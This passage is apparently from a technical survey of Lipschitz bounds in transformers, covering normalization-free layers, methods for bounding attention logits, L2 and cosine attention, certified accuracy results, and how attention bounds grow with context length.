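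For Llama-style models, the best starting values of α decreased with model width. Zhu and colleagues used 0.8 in attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere for the model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.2 and 0.05 for the one with 70 billion. Training then changes α, and in two vision models its final values closely followed the inverse standard deviation of the inputs, so α does the rescaling that normalization did, but with one factor for all tokens.

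How well such models perform depends heavily on who trained them and on how much data:

| Model and training data | Loss with normalization | Loss with Dynamic Tanh | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 200 billion tokens | 1.59 | 1.60 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama 70B, 200 billion tokens | 1.45 | 1.45 | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, OpenWebText | 2.94 | 2.97 | Chen and colleagues |
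| GPT-2 type, 64 million parameters, 1 million tokens | 9.38 | 6.82 | Verma |
| GPT-2 type, 64 million parameters, 118 million tokens | 3.63 | 4.31 | Verma |

Losses are comparable only within a row, and Zhu and colleagues report training loss, while the others report validation loss. The Llama models also matched their normalized counterparts in average score on 15 benchmark tasks. To achieve these results, Zhu and colleagues had to tune the starting value of α and add a learned scale after the embedding.

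The last two rows come from *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026). Verma trained models with up to 3.78 billion parameters on small datasets. With 64 million parameters and a million training tokens, the normalized model memorized its training text, and replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh limited this memorization. With more data, the same restriction hurt performance. At 3.78 billion parameters and 118 million tokens, the loss was 27.9% higher with Dynamic Tanh than with normalization. Two of six Llama-style runs with Dynamic Tanh failed. In a follow-up with three runs per variant, all three converged when Verma replaced SwiGLU with a GELU-based layer. Verma suspects that the products in SwiGLU enlarge the signals until they reach the flat part of tanh.

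All of Verma's runs used fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal ratio of roughly 20. But Zhu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter and showed no penalty, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Tuning may also contribute, since Verma found that raising α steadily reduced the penalty at 118 million tokens. A larger α also increases the Lipschitz constant, however, which suggests a trade-off.

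In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve than tanh(αx) and chose Derf, which uses erf(αx + c) with a learned shift c. Since erf is a rescaled Gaussian distribution function whose steepest slope is 2/√π, Derf's slopes lie between 0 and about 1.13α. Derf matched LayerNorm's loss of 2.94 on GPT-2, though this language result is for a single model of 124 million parameters. On image classification with a standard vision transformer, Derf scored 82.8% and LayerNorm 82.3%. A rejected candidate, x/√(x² + 1), also scored 82.3%; it is RMSNorm's formula for a single coordinate with ε = 1.

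Chen and colleagues also tested whether the curve has to be bounded. A certificate needs it to be, because an unbounded curve would let arbitrarily long tokens reach the attention head and so remove the global bound. Slowly growing unbounded functions such as arcsinh trained successfully, but cutting them off at a fixed height raised accuracy slightly, from 82.2% to as much as 82.4%. A plain linear function failed to train.

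Byun and colleagues consider Dynamic Tanh fragile in deep models and combine tanh with an explicit, data-driven component. If a tanh layer's scale depends on the token, tanh alone no longer determines the layer's slope, so a certificate must also account for changes in the scale, as it does for s in RMSNorm.

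## Bounding attention logits

Normalization limits the length of the tokens entering an attention head, but the logits can still become very large if training enlarges the query and key matrices. Developers therefore often limit the logits as well to keep training stable. None of the usual methods gives attention a global Lipschitz constant on its own.

### Why logits grow

Let Q and K be the query and key matrices of a head, and dₕ the dimension of its queries. The logit for tokens i and j has magnitude at most

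‖xᵢ‖ · ‖xⱼ‖ · ‖Q‖ · ‖K‖ / √dₕ.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, uses essentially this inequality to locate the problem. RMSNorm limits the first two factors, so sustained growth has to come from the matrices. If both matrices double, the logits quadruple. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the growth in small models by raising the learning rate, and attributed it to longer queries and keys rather than better alignment between them.

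The problem became prominent when Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. The logits had become so large that almost all of a token's attention weight fell on a single other token. Applying layer normalization to the queries and keys stopped the divergence, and the group then trained a model with 22 billion parameters.

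Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the entropy of the attention weights, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. This entropy is log n when n tokens have equal weight and approaches zero as one token's weight approaches one. Across several tasks, low entropy accompanied oscillating or diverging loss. To test whether the link was causal, they cut a vision transformer's softmax temperature to a tenth of its value partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than one trained without the change. Only the early cut pushed the curvature of the loss past the level at which training steps diverge. This is decent evidence that sharp attention can destabilize training, although a sudden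 tenfold change is harsher than gradual growth in the logits.

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low the entropy can go. Their bound depends on σ, the product of the norms of the merged query-key matrix and XXᵀ. For 100 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 4.61, the entropy is at least 2.48 at σ = 5, 0.047 at σ = 10 and 0.000004 at σ = 20.

Large logits do not necessarily harm a finished model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used open model, and logits above 100 in 26 to 28 of its heads. Query and key biases cause these large values, which occur in heads that place most of their attention on a few fixed tokens. Further training barely changed the maximum. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the size of a single logit is a poor guide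 to the attention weights.

### How the remedies work

*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020) proposed **query-key normalization** for machine translation. The layer divides each query and key by its Euclidean norm, so their inner product is a cosine between −1 and 1, and then multiplies that product by a learned number g. No logit can therefore exceed g in magnitude. The initial value of g is log₂(L² − L), where L is close to the length of the longest training sequences, which gives about 12.4 for L = 75. On five translation tasks with little training data, the method and an accompanying change of normalization layer together raised the average score by 0.93 BLEU points.

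Most later models instead apply RMSNorm to queries and keys, with an ε and learned scale vectors, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes. Each query or key then has length at most √dₕ times the largest entry of its scale vector. After the division by √dₕ, the logits stay within √dₕ times the product of these two largest entries. For dₕ = 64 and scales of 1, the limit is 8. Applying rotary embeddings afterwards doesn't change the limit, because they preserve length. But some models compute one normalization factor for all heads together, which *SwiftQK* (2026) calls layerwise. The whole length could then be concentrated in a single head, so with twelve heads the limit rises from 8 to 96.

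**Soft capping** replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c). Small logits hardly change, and large ones approach ±c. Google's Gemma 2 used c = 50 for attention logits and c = 30 for next-token logits, according to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026).

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, **spectral reparameterization**, writes a weight matrix as Ŵ = γW/‖W‖ and trains γ and W. The norm of Ŵ is then |γ|, a single number that changes smoothly. Training can still make γ arbitrarily large, so the method influences the logits but doesn't bound them. Fixing the norm would give a bound, but in their image-classification comparison it reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 69.8%. They also removed the layer normalization before each sublayer, so nothing limits the size of the tokens in that model either.

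**Weight clipping** limits logits without changing the network's architecture. *Kimi K2* introduced a version called QK-Clip, in which the training code records the largest logit S that each head produces on the current batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the code multiplies both Q and K by √(τ/S) after the optimizer's step, which scales the head's logits by τ/S. Kimi K2's compressed form of attention needs a slightly different split. Moonshot developed QK-Clip for Muon, an optimizer whose updates have equal singular values, after a Muon test run with 53 billion parameters produced logits above 1,000. With τ = 100, 12.7% of Kimi K2's heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. In a smaller test, even τ = 30 had a negligible effect on the loss.

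QK-Clip checks logits against its threshold of 100 only on training batches, so another prompt may produce larger logits. It also uses the largest signed logit, so a logit of −500 does not trigger it. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) moves the limit into the optimizer.

### What current models use

Query-key normalization is now the most common of these methods in open models, judging by the fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* as of late November 2026. Gemma 4, MiniMax M3 and M3's October successor all use it. Meta's 816-billion-parameter October model omits the learned scales, which could otherwise grow during training. Google moved away from soft capping in attention. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) notes that Gemma 3 already applied RMSNorm inside the attention layer.

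*Kimi K2* rejected query-key normalization because its multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores keys in compressed form, never computes the full keys when generating text. *QK-Normed MLA* later removed the need to store full keys, and Raschka lists ERNIE 5.5 Flash, a base model from November 2026, with both MLA and query-key normalization. QK-Clip is also still used, for instance in *Motif 3* (2026), where the attention kernel outputs each head's largest logit with almost no overhead.

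Two recent designs put limits elsewhere. A 594-billion-parameter model from November 2026 clips the length of queries and keys instead of normalizing them. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that Kimi K3 applies soft caps of 4 and 25 to the two factors of its gated units, which keeps their product within 100.

### What a logit bound guarantees

Suppose that all n logits in a row lie between −s and s. A token's weight is smallest when its own logit is −s and all the others are s. It is then

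e⁻ˢ / (e⁻ˢ + (n − 1)eˢ) = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e²ˢ).

If every logit lies between −s and s, each attention weight over n tokens lies between 1/(1 + (n − 1)e²ˢ) and 1/(1 + (n − 1)e⁻²ˢ). For s = 1 and 1,000 tokens, these limits are 0.00014 and 0.0073. For s = 50, the cap used in Gemma 2, the lower limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which is too small to be useful in practice.

A small s strengthens the constraint on softmax. The eigenvalue bound of Yudin and colleagues implies that the slope of softmax never exceeds the largest weight, so for s = 1 and 1,000 tokens it is at most 0.0073 instead of 0.5. The set of logits between −s and s is convex, so the local version of the Baillon–Haddad theorem applies, and the factor in the cocoercivity constraint rises from 2 to about 136. However, this gain requires every head to spread its attention widely. It also doesn't ensure a small slope for the whole attention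 head, because the tokens that the weights multiply can still be arbitrarily far apart.

### Testing the remedies on three tokens

The earlier example with tokens 0, t and −t showed that plain attention has no global Lipschitz constant. With A = V = 1, the first output has slope 1/3 + 2t²/3 with respect to the first token. All three of that token's logits are zero at this point, so the example satisfies any logit bound.

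Soft capping does not reduce the slope here, because tanh has slope 1 at zero. Even a cap of c = 1, far too strict for a real model, leaves the slope at 67 for t = 10. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 then raises its output to 4.66, compared with 5.76 without the cap. In a certificate, the cap is one more function with slopes between 0 and 1, applied after the product that causes the problem. Bounding the values as well would not be enough, since the keys could still grow and the slope would increase in proportion to t.

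In one dimension, spectral reparameterization with γ = 1 leaves the head unchanged. Weight clipping replaces A with a smaller positive number, so the slope still grows like t². If the largest token in training had size 10, the largest logit was 100, and a clipping threshold of 100 would not have changed A.

Query-key normalization does change the growth. Near zero the normalized query has slope 1/√ε, while the normalized keys are close to 1 and −1. The slope of the output becomes

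1/3 + 2t²/(3√(ε(t² + ε))),

which is close to 2t/(3√ε) for large t. Growth is now linear, but the values are still unbounded and so is the slope. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and t = 10 it is about 2,100, some thirty times steeper than without normalization. The remedy reduces the slope only once t exceeds 1/√ε, or about 316. Without any ε, as in the formula of Henry and colleagues, the output jumps when the query passes through zero.

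Clipping by length avoids this. It shortens only queries and keys that are longer than some limit, so it is a projection onto a ball, which has Lipschitz constant 1. With a limit of 1 and t ≥ 1, the slope is 1/3 + 2t/3.

| Remedy | Logit bound for all inputs | Slope at t = 10 | Slope at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67 | 670,000 |
| Soft capping | c | 67 | 670,000 |
| Spectral reparameterization, γ = 1 | None | 67 | 670,000 |
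| Weight clipping, τ = 100, largest training token 10 | None | 67 | 670,000 |
| Query-key normalization, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 2,100 | 210,000 |
| Clipping queries and keys to length 1 | 1 | 7 | 670 |

A certificate that the slope is finite for all inputs has to bound the values and the lengths of the queries and keys. Bounding only the logits is not enough, and it is unnecessary if the model normalizes tokens before attention, because that already bounds the queries, keys and values. In such a model, the effect of also bounding the logits depends on the slope of the method used to bound them.

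Take tokens of length at most R, and a step with Lipschitz constant m that limits queries and keys to length √dₕ. If every token moves by at most δ, each logit moves by at most m(‖Q‖ + ‖K‖)δ. By the same argument as for ordinary attention on normalized tokens, the head has constant

‖V‖(1 + mR(‖Q‖ + ‖K‖)).

With GPT-2 small's dimensions and weight matrices of norm 1, ordinary attention has a bound of 193. Clipping has m = 1 and lowers the bound to 56. Query-key normalization with ε = 10⁻⁵ has m = 316 and raises it to about 17,500. A token of normal length with a zero query, placed between two opposite neighbours, reaches a slope of about 5,800, so the increase is not just due to a loose estimate. The bound for normalization grows in proportion to the norms of Q and K, not to their product, but here both norms would have to exceed 91 before it fell below ordinary attention's. Raising ε to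 0.01 lowers the normalization bound to about 555.

### The cost of softer attention

Raising the temperature shrinks all logits and makes the head less sensitive, but it also limits how much weight one token can receive. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) measured this sensitivity in all 144 heads of GPT-2. At temperatures below 0.1, the largest response to a small change in the logits grew in inverse proportion to the temperature, as the Lipschitz constant of softmax does. At temperatures of 1 and above, the largest response was about a hundred times smaller, and attention was less selective.

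The logits required for sharp attention grow with the logarithm of the context length. Suppose that one of n keys matches the query perfectly, with logit s, and the others are perpendicular to it, with logit zero. For the match to receive 90% of the weight, s must be at least log(9(n − 1)), which is 9.1 for a thousand tokens and 16 for a million. Query-key normalization with dₕ = 128 and scales of 1 limits s to 11.3, so the match would get only 7.6% of the weight over a million tokens. A head can do better if the other keys point away from the query, and learned scales can raise the limit. Still, the limit could make normalization harmful in long contexts. Cohere reportedly dropped normalization from its small model Tiny Aya for long-context reasons, though the source is only a reader's comment on an article by Raschka.

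Bounding the logits keeps the certified constant of a single head moderate. If R²‖A‖ = s, no logit exceeds s, and a head on normalized tokens has constant ‖V‖(1 + 2s). With ‖V‖ = 1 and s = 16, which is enough for the perfect match over a million tokens, the constant is 33. But twelve such heads plus the residual connection give 397, and twelve blocks multiply this to about 10³¹, even if normalization and the feed-forward layers add no further factor.

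## Attention variants with a global Lipschitz bound

Bounding the logits alone does not make attention globally Lipschitz, so some designs change the attention formula to make distant tokens lose their influence or to bound the values as well.

### L2 attention

The L2 attention of Kim and colleagues scores two tokens by the distance between query and key,

zᵢⱼ = −‖xᵢQ − xⱼK‖²/√dₕ,

and then applies softmax as usual. Expanding the square gives 2⟨xᵢQ, xⱼK⟩ − ‖xⱼK‖² − ‖xᵢQ‖², all divided by √dₕ. The last term is the same for every j, so softmax ignores it. L2 attention is thus dot-product attention with doubled logits and a penalty for long keys.

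The penalty alone does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant. For one-dimensional tokens t and 3t, with Q = 2 and K = 1, the first token's query is 2t, halfway between the keys t and 3t, so both tokens get weight 1/2 however large t is. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is 1/2 − t², which is −99.5 at t = 10.

Kim and colleagues therefore require Q = K. Each token's query then coincides with its own key, so its logit for itself is 0 and all its other logits are negative or zero. To see why this is enough, write yⱼ = xⱼQ/dₕ^(1/4), so that the logits become −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖². The Jacobian still contains the covariance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is what grew without limit in the dot-product case. But if rⱼ is the distance from yᵢ to yⱼ, the total variance is now at most

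Σ rⱼ² exp(−rⱼ²) / (1 + Σ exp(−rⱼ²)),

where both sums run over the other tokens. The 1 in the denominator is the token's own contribution. A distant token adds almost nothing, because the exponential shrinks much faster than rⱼ² grows. The fraction is largest when all the other tokens are equally far away, and its maximum c satisfies c·exp(c + 1) = n − 1. For 3 tokens c is 0.46, and for 1,000 tokens it is 4.4.

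In the three-token example with tokens 0, t and −t, and with Q = K = 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token becomes

(1 + 4t² exp(−t²)) / (1 + 2 exp(−t²)).

It never exceeds 1.65, and at t = 10 it is 1.00, compared with 67 for dot-product attention.

One more change is necessary because Q usually maps tokens to a smaller space. Two tokens can then have the same key and still be far apart in directions that Q maps to zero. The distance penalty doesn't depend on those directions, but the values can. Kim and colleagues remove them by multiplying the averaged tokens by QQᵀ/√dₕ before applying the value matrix.

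With these two changes the bound holds for all inputs. In the Euclidean norm, a layer with several heads has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√(n/dₕ) · (4c + 1) · √(Σₕ ‖Qₕ‖²‖Vₕ‖²) · ‖O‖,

where Vₕ is the value matrix of head h and O the output matrix. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, 1,024 tokens and matrices of norm 1, this is about 260. The corresponding bound for normalization followed by ordinary attention was about 730,000, although that figure measures changes by the token that moves most, and the extra factor QQᵀ/√dₕ also makes the L2 layer's output smaller.

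Kim and colleagues tested the layer on character-level text from the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of English. With a tuned learning-rate schedule, replacing dot products with distances barely changed the test loss, and tying Q and K raised it slightly. With a fixed learning rate, dot-product models became unstable beyond 10 layers and reached a loss of 1.017 at best, while L2 models with tied weights trained stably at up to 18 layers and reached 1.008. When they also divided each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, which makes the layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1, the loss with two layers rose from 1.168 to 1.246. With 16 layers it fell to 1.029, so extra depth made up for most of the lost performance. These bounds cover only the attention layers, not the whole model.

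Tying the weights has a drawback that such a small test may not reveal. Since a token's logit for itself is always the highest, no other token can receive more than half of its attention. A head therefore can't copy the previous token, as some heads in ordinary language models do, unless later layers subtract the token's own contribution.

### Cosine attention and rescaled logits

LipsFormer (Qi et al., 2023), a vision transformer, keeps dot products but normalizes queries, keys and values, each with a small constant ε in the denominator. It multiplies the logits by τ and the output by ν. It replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so small tokens no longer cause steep slopes in the normalization layers.

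Newhouse and colleagues quote LipsFormer's bound for one attention layer:

(2ν/√ε) · (N(N − 1)τ‖K‖ + (N − 1)τ‖Q‖ + N‖V‖).

It requires ε > 0 and a limit on the weight norms, but no limit on the inputs. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer's official code sets ε = 0, which may rule out any finite bound. With ε = 10⁻⁶, τ = 12, ν = 1, N = 128 and matrices of norm 1, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁸. (Newhouse and colleagues take N to be the head dimension, although its role in the formula suggests the number of tokens.)

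A short argument does much better. If every token moves by at most δ, each normalized query moves by at most ‖Q‖δ/√ε, and similarly for keys and values. All of these vectors have length at most 1, so each output moves by at most

(ν/√ε) · (τ(‖Q‖ + ‖K‖) + ‖V‖) · δ.

This gives a constant of 25,000 for any number of tokens. Converting it to the Euclidean norm for 128 tokens multiplies it by √128, giving about 280,000. The published formula gives a value about 1,400 times larger. Over twelve attention layers, the difference would be nearly forty orders of magnitude.

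LipschitzNorm, which Dasoulas and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the values alone and rescales the logits according to the size of the input. A simple version of the idea uses the logits

zᵢⱼ = g · xᵢAxⱼᵀ / (‖A‖M²),

where M is the length of the longest token and g is a fixed number. No logit exceeds g in magnitude. If every token moves by at most δ, the logits change by at most 4gδ/M to first order, half of it from the numerator and half from M. The resulting weight changes multiply values of length at most M‖V‖, so M cancels and the head has the constant

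‖V‖(1 + 4g)

for all inputs, without any normalization layer. With g = 16, enough for a perfect match to stand out among a million tokens, and ‖V‖ = 1, this is 65. The drawback is that a single very long token flattens the attention among all the others. Among tokens a tenth as long as the longest, logits can't exceed g/100. A model that generates text would also have to compute M from earlier tokens only.

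### Training a transformer under a Lipschitz limit

A bound that depends on weight norms is useful only if training keeps those norms small. LipsFormer does not constrain them during training. Newhouse and colleagues aimed to constrain them when training language models.

Newhouse and colleagues rely on Muon, an optimizer whose updates have equal singular values. An update at learning rate η can raise the norm of a weight matrix by at most η. If weight decay also multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step, a norm that starts below 1/λ can never exceed it. The more common optimizer AdamW does not guarantee this bound. Spectral normalization enforces a limit by dividing a matrix by its largest singular value, but this shrinks all the singular values. Newhouse and colleagues' own method, the spectral soft cap, applies the polynomials x − αx³ and x + αx³ in turn to the singular values, which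 lowers the large ones and barely changes the small ones.

They also rebuilt the transformer. They removed layer normalization, query-key normalization and the soft cap on the output logits, and replaced the squared ReLU, whose slope is unbounded, with GELU divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289. To keep residual connections from doubling the Lipschitz constant, they replaced x + g(x), in a model with N sublayers, by the average

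((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · g(x),

which has constant at most 1 if g does. In attention, they divided the inner products by dₕ and not by √dₕ. If queries, keys and values have a root mean square of at most q, k and v, attention then has Lipschitz constant max(1, v·max(q, k)) with respect to these three inputs together. They also divide the output by 3, because one token supplies all three.

If every weight norm is at most 1, all these constants stay near 1 at any depth. Larger norms made the models more accurate but also made the bound explode:

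| Model with 145 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | None enforced | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

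The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text. Its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ corresponds to an average factor of 10¹¹ for each of its 24 sublayers.

Flat attention probably contributes to the poor result at a bound of 10. When queries and keys have a root mean square of at most 1, dividing their dot products by dₕ keeps every logit between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 tokens no attention weight can exceed 0.0073. A larger attention scale would allow sharper attention but also increase the bound.

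Even the bound of 10 constrains individual logits only weakly, because it limits the root mean square change across all output logits relative to that of the input token that changes most. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it allows the gap between two logits to change by up to √2 · √50,257 · 10 ≈ 3,170 times the change in the input. If the top token leads by 1, it is certain to stay on top only for input changes with a root mean square below about 0.0003. Token vectors have a root mean square of up to 1, so the certificate does not cover replacing one word with another. The fast approximation used for spectral normalization also let weight norms exceed their limits by around 10%, so a rigorous certificate would need guaranteed upper bounds on the final norms.

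Results were better on a much smaller task. A three-block model trained on Shakespeare's works, character by character, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a standard baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

### Certified accuracy in vision

Researchers have reported certified accuracy mainly for image classifiers. It is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which it can prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, give the rule: in the Euclidean norm, a prediction is safe up to a radius of

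(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) converted pretrained vision transformers to L2 attention, then alternated between shrinking the weights and restoring each layer's original outputs. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the Lipschitz bound from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1. Ordinary accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.1%, and certified accuracy at the usual radius of 36/255 rose from zero to 33.1%.

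On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they treated 14 pretrained models but could certify images only for the two smallest, which reached 21.7% and 17.3%. The rule above explains the cutoff. The smallest model has a bound of 10.9, so its top score has to lead by 2.2 to certify a radius of 36/255. The next larger model of the same family has a bound of 72.9, so its top score has to lead by 14.6.

Other groups obtained better results by removing attention:

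| How image patches exchange information | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| L2 attention | 33.1% | Gupta and Verma |
| OLSA, a 1-Lipschitz attention layer | 56.6% | Hu, Zou and colleagues |
| Learned weights that ignore the input | 62.6% | Hu, Zou and colleagues |
| Shifts to neighbouring patches | 63.2% | Menon and colleagues |
| Convolutions | 66.9% | Hu, Zou and colleagues |

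The middle rows come from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) and *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025). The models differ in size and training, but the OLSA model and the model with fixed weights differ only in the layer that replaces attention. Hu, Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the loose Lipschitz bounds of the available attention layers.

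The figure for shifts depends on how dropout was implemented. Menon and colleagues multiply their Lipschitz bound by 1 minus the dropout rate, the fraction of signals that they switch off at random during training. This is valid only if the finished network scales its signals down by the same factor. PyTorch, which they used, scales signals up during training by default and leaves them unchanged afterwards. Unless they changed this default, their certified accuracies are too high.

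### Does a small constant limit what a model can express?

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that a classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant without losing accuracy, despite the common objection that such networks can represent fewer functions. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes the constant 1 and leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged, so accuracy and robustness stay the same. By this argument, even the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ has a 1-Lipschitz version that is equally accurate.

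But a language model has to produce probabilities, and dividing its logits by 10²⁶⁴ would make every next token almost equally likely. A different argument uses the fact that text is discrete, so two different texts can't be arbitrarily close together. Suppose the vectors of any two tokens differ by a root mean square of at least 1, and all output logits lie between −30 and 30, as in Gemma 2. Two different texts of the same length then differ by at least 1 in some position, and their logits differ by at most 60. The model's Lipschitz constant on actual texts is thus at most 60, measuring the input by the token that changes most and the output by the logit that changes most. A theorem of McShane extends each logit to all other inputs without increasing its constant. So there is a function with Lipschitz constant 60 that makes the same predictions as the original model on every text of that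 length.

A transformer of reasonable size may not be able to represent that function, which gives the objection some force. According to Hu, Zou and colleagues, theoretical work by Bubeck and Sellke shows that a smooth decision boundary can require more parameters than a non-smooth one by a factor equal to the dimension of the data. Building a network from layers that each have Lipschitz constant 1 restricts it further. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) prove that such networks with popular activation functions cannot represent some 1-Lipschitz functions, even in one dimension, and propose a more expressive activation function.

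There is also good evidence that loose bounds and training methods account for much of the loss. A better proof shrinks the bound for LipsFormer's attention by a factor of 1,400 without changing the model. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small feed-forward networks to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one with ordinary training had a bound of 7,619, and the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2. Size also helps, as *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled an attention-free 1-Lipschitz image classifier to between one and two billion parameters, and it was still improving. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius.

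For language models, the drop in accuracy from 39.4% to 21.2% at a bound of 10 does not settle the dispute, because Newhouse and colleagues limited each layer separately and computed the bound layer by layer. A model they trained with larger weight norms could have a true Lipschitz constant much smaller than its computed bound.

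## How attention bounds grow with context length

Some of the attention bounds so far do not depend on the number of tokens, n, while others grow like √n. Much of the difference comes from the choice of norm. The Euclidean norm combines the changes of all tokens, whereas the largest-token norm measures only the largest change in any single token.

### One token that all the others attend to

Take one-dimensional tokens with A = V = 1. Put the first token at 10 and the other n − 1 at 5. Each of the others has a logit of 50 for the first token and 25 for the rest, so even among a million tokens it puts more than 99.99% of its weight on the first. All n outputs are therefore close to 10. If the first token moves by δ, every output moves by about δ, and the Euclidean norm of the change is

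√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = √n · δ.

The slope is √n, which is 10 for 100 tokens and 1,000 for a million. In the largest-token norm, the input and the output both change by about δ, so this movement has slope 1 for any n. The finite-gain bound contains √n for the same reason.

The local Lipschitz constant of attention grows with the context length n only when many tokens attend to the same one. If all tokens are identical, each output is a plain average, and Castin and colleagues note that the constant is then 1 for V = I, regardless of n.

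### The same Jacobian in two norms

Let every token have length at most R, and let token j change by εⱼ. To first order, the change in output i is the sum of three terms:

- from the query, εᵢACᵢV
- from the keys, Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xᵢAεⱼᵀ)(xⱼ − mᵢ)V
- from the values, Σⱼ pᵢⱼεⱼV

Here mᵢ is again the average of the tokens under the weights of token i, and Cᵢ is their covariance.

If no token moves by more than δ, the query and key terms are each at most ‖V‖‖A‖R²δ, and the value term is at most ‖V‖δ. As in the earlier bound for normalized tokens, the local Lipschitz constant in the largest-token norm is therefore at most

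‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²)

for every n. The context length drops out because each sum over j is a weighted average.

In the Euclidean norm, the query term still contributes ‖V‖‖A‖R², since it depends only on the change of token i itself. The key and value terms depend on all the changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each is at most a constant times √(Σⱼ pᵢⱼ‖εⱼ‖²). Summing the squares over all outputs gives Σⱼ cⱼ‖εⱼ‖², where cⱼ, the total attention that token j receives, can be as large as n. The bound becomes

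‖V‖(‖A‖R² + √n(1 + ‖A‖R²)).

For the earlier head with GPT-2 small's dimensions and matrices of norm 1, ‖A‖R² is 96. The largest-token bound is 193 at any length, while the Euclidean bound grows from about 1,070 for 100 tokens to about 97,000 for a million.

If the attention weights at an input are known, Emadi multiplies the term 2‖A‖R² by

θ = 4 · max p(S)(1 − p(S)),

where p(S) is the total weight on a set S of tokens and the maximum runs over all sets. θ is close to 1 whenever one can split the tokens into two groups with about half the weight each. Spreading attention evenly over more tokens therefore doesn't help, even though it lowers the Euclidean slope of softmax to 1/n. A single dominant token does help: at 90% of the weight, θ is 0.36. Emadi followed three models with 774 million parameters through their first 2,000 training steps. The average largest weight in a row rose from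 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of a lower bound on θ never fell below 0.995 in any sampled layer. So for at least half of the sampled rows, knowing the weights would barely have improved the bound.

### How tight the Euclidean bound is

Castin and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order,

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

Their theorem for unmasked attention has 4n + 1, but the proof supports n + 1. The bound is at least the sum of the three terms above, because their proof replaces the square of that sum with three times the sum of the squares.

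They also prove a lower bound for V = I. Let γ be the larger of two numbers, minus the smallest real eigenvalue of A and an eighth of the largest. Some input within radius R then has a slope of at least

√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)).

This is at least √(n − 1)/2 when n ≤ 1 + e^(2γR²). For γR² = 100, which is at the low end of the estimates for BERT and GPT-2, the condition holds up to about 10⁸⁶ tokens.

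The lower bound does not contain the factor ‖A‖R² that multiplies √n in the upper bound, but an example in the plane shows that the slope can grow with this factor. Let A = V = I, with two tokens at (8, 6) and (8, −6) and the other n − 2 at (5, 0). Each token at (5, 0) has a logit of 40 for each of the first two tokens and 25 for each token at (5, 0), so it splits nearly all its attention equally between the first two. Moving the token at (8, 6) to the right by a small δ raises its logit by 5δ and its weight by about 1.25δ. That weight shifts from the token at (8, −6), 12 units away, so each of the n − 2 outputs moves by about 15δ. For 1,000 tokens the Euclidean slope is about 474, compared with an upper bound of about 3,300. Enlarging the whole arrangement by a factor r multiplies the slope by about r².

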